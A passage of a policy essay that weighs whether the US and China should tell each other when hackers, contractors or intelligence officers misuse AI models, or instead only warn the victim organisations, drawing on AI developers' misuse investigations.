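| Students who sell stolen data | The addresses and the description | Arrest them and tell Washington | It doesn't |
| A contractor who sells to the police | Less, in case his customers read it | Punish him alone, or say it found nothing | When Beijing has to answer |
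| An intelligence officer | Nothing | Deny everything if Washington protests publicly | Before the first message |

The scheme works well against the students because each country has a victim, the Chinese police can make the arrests, and neither government has anything to hide.

The effect of telling Beijing about the contractor depends on who he was working for, which Washington may not know. If he robbed the parcel firm for himself, Beijing might be glad to hear about it, since the firm is Chinese. If a police bureau had ordered the attack on the payroll firm, the bureau would learn from the message that the Americans had noticed and roughly how. The Ministry of Public Security was the FBI's partner in the Dubai raid, but American prosecutors also charged officers from the ministry alongside i-Soon's staff, so an American official could not be sure which part of the ministry would read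 the message.

Washington would have no use for the scheme in the officer's case. It could instead bring charges, impose sanctions or complain to the Chinese ambassador. Beijing would have the same choices if a Chinese company caught an American officer using its model, and would be equally unlikely to report him to Washington through a scheme for catching criminals.

The company usually can't tell at the start which of these people it is dealing with. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of GTG-1002, and in the Syrian case it could not confidently tell a contractor from an agency even after its investigation. Requiring a firm finding before anyone sent a message would give the thief plenty of time to finish, but without that requirement Washington would sometimes warn a Chinese agency about its own operation.

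The two governments might also disagree about whether any misuse had occurred. Anthropic banned the account that was trying to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Beijing regards some of those fighters as terrorists, so it could describe this as counterterrorism and ask why an American company had interfered.

### Warning the victims instead

Supporters of cooperation can reply that the payroll firm and the parcel firm need to know only that someone is inside their networks, which accounts he is using and how he got in. That information is the same whether the attacker is a student, a contractor or an officer, and the company can pass it on in the first hour.

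Developers already warn some victims. During its ten-day investigation of GTG-1002, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. A scheme limited to warnings would extend such warnings across borders, so an American company could alert a victim in Guangdong and a Chinese company could alert one in Texas.

Flaws in widely used products need more care, because a government that learns of a flaw before the product's maker has fixed it may be tempted to exploit it. A company that discovers such a flaw should therefore tell the maker first and the two governments only when a fix is ready.

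Warnings have disadvantages. They don't punish anyone, so the attacker can move on to another victim. An organisation may also respond differently to a spy than to a thief. A firm that expects a ransom demand will check its backups, while one that suspects espionage will want to know which of its customers the intruder was reading about. And a government could still object to a warning if the victim was one of its own intelligence targets.

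The governments' new channel could carry these warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that the governments had not publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Officials could begin with cases that embarrass neither side. In describing the Changsha group, Anthropic says it banned accounts and added monitoring, but doesn't mention warning the Chinese companies the group had attacked. A warning would have helped Chinese victims of hackers who may have been only students, and it need not have revealed any American secrets.
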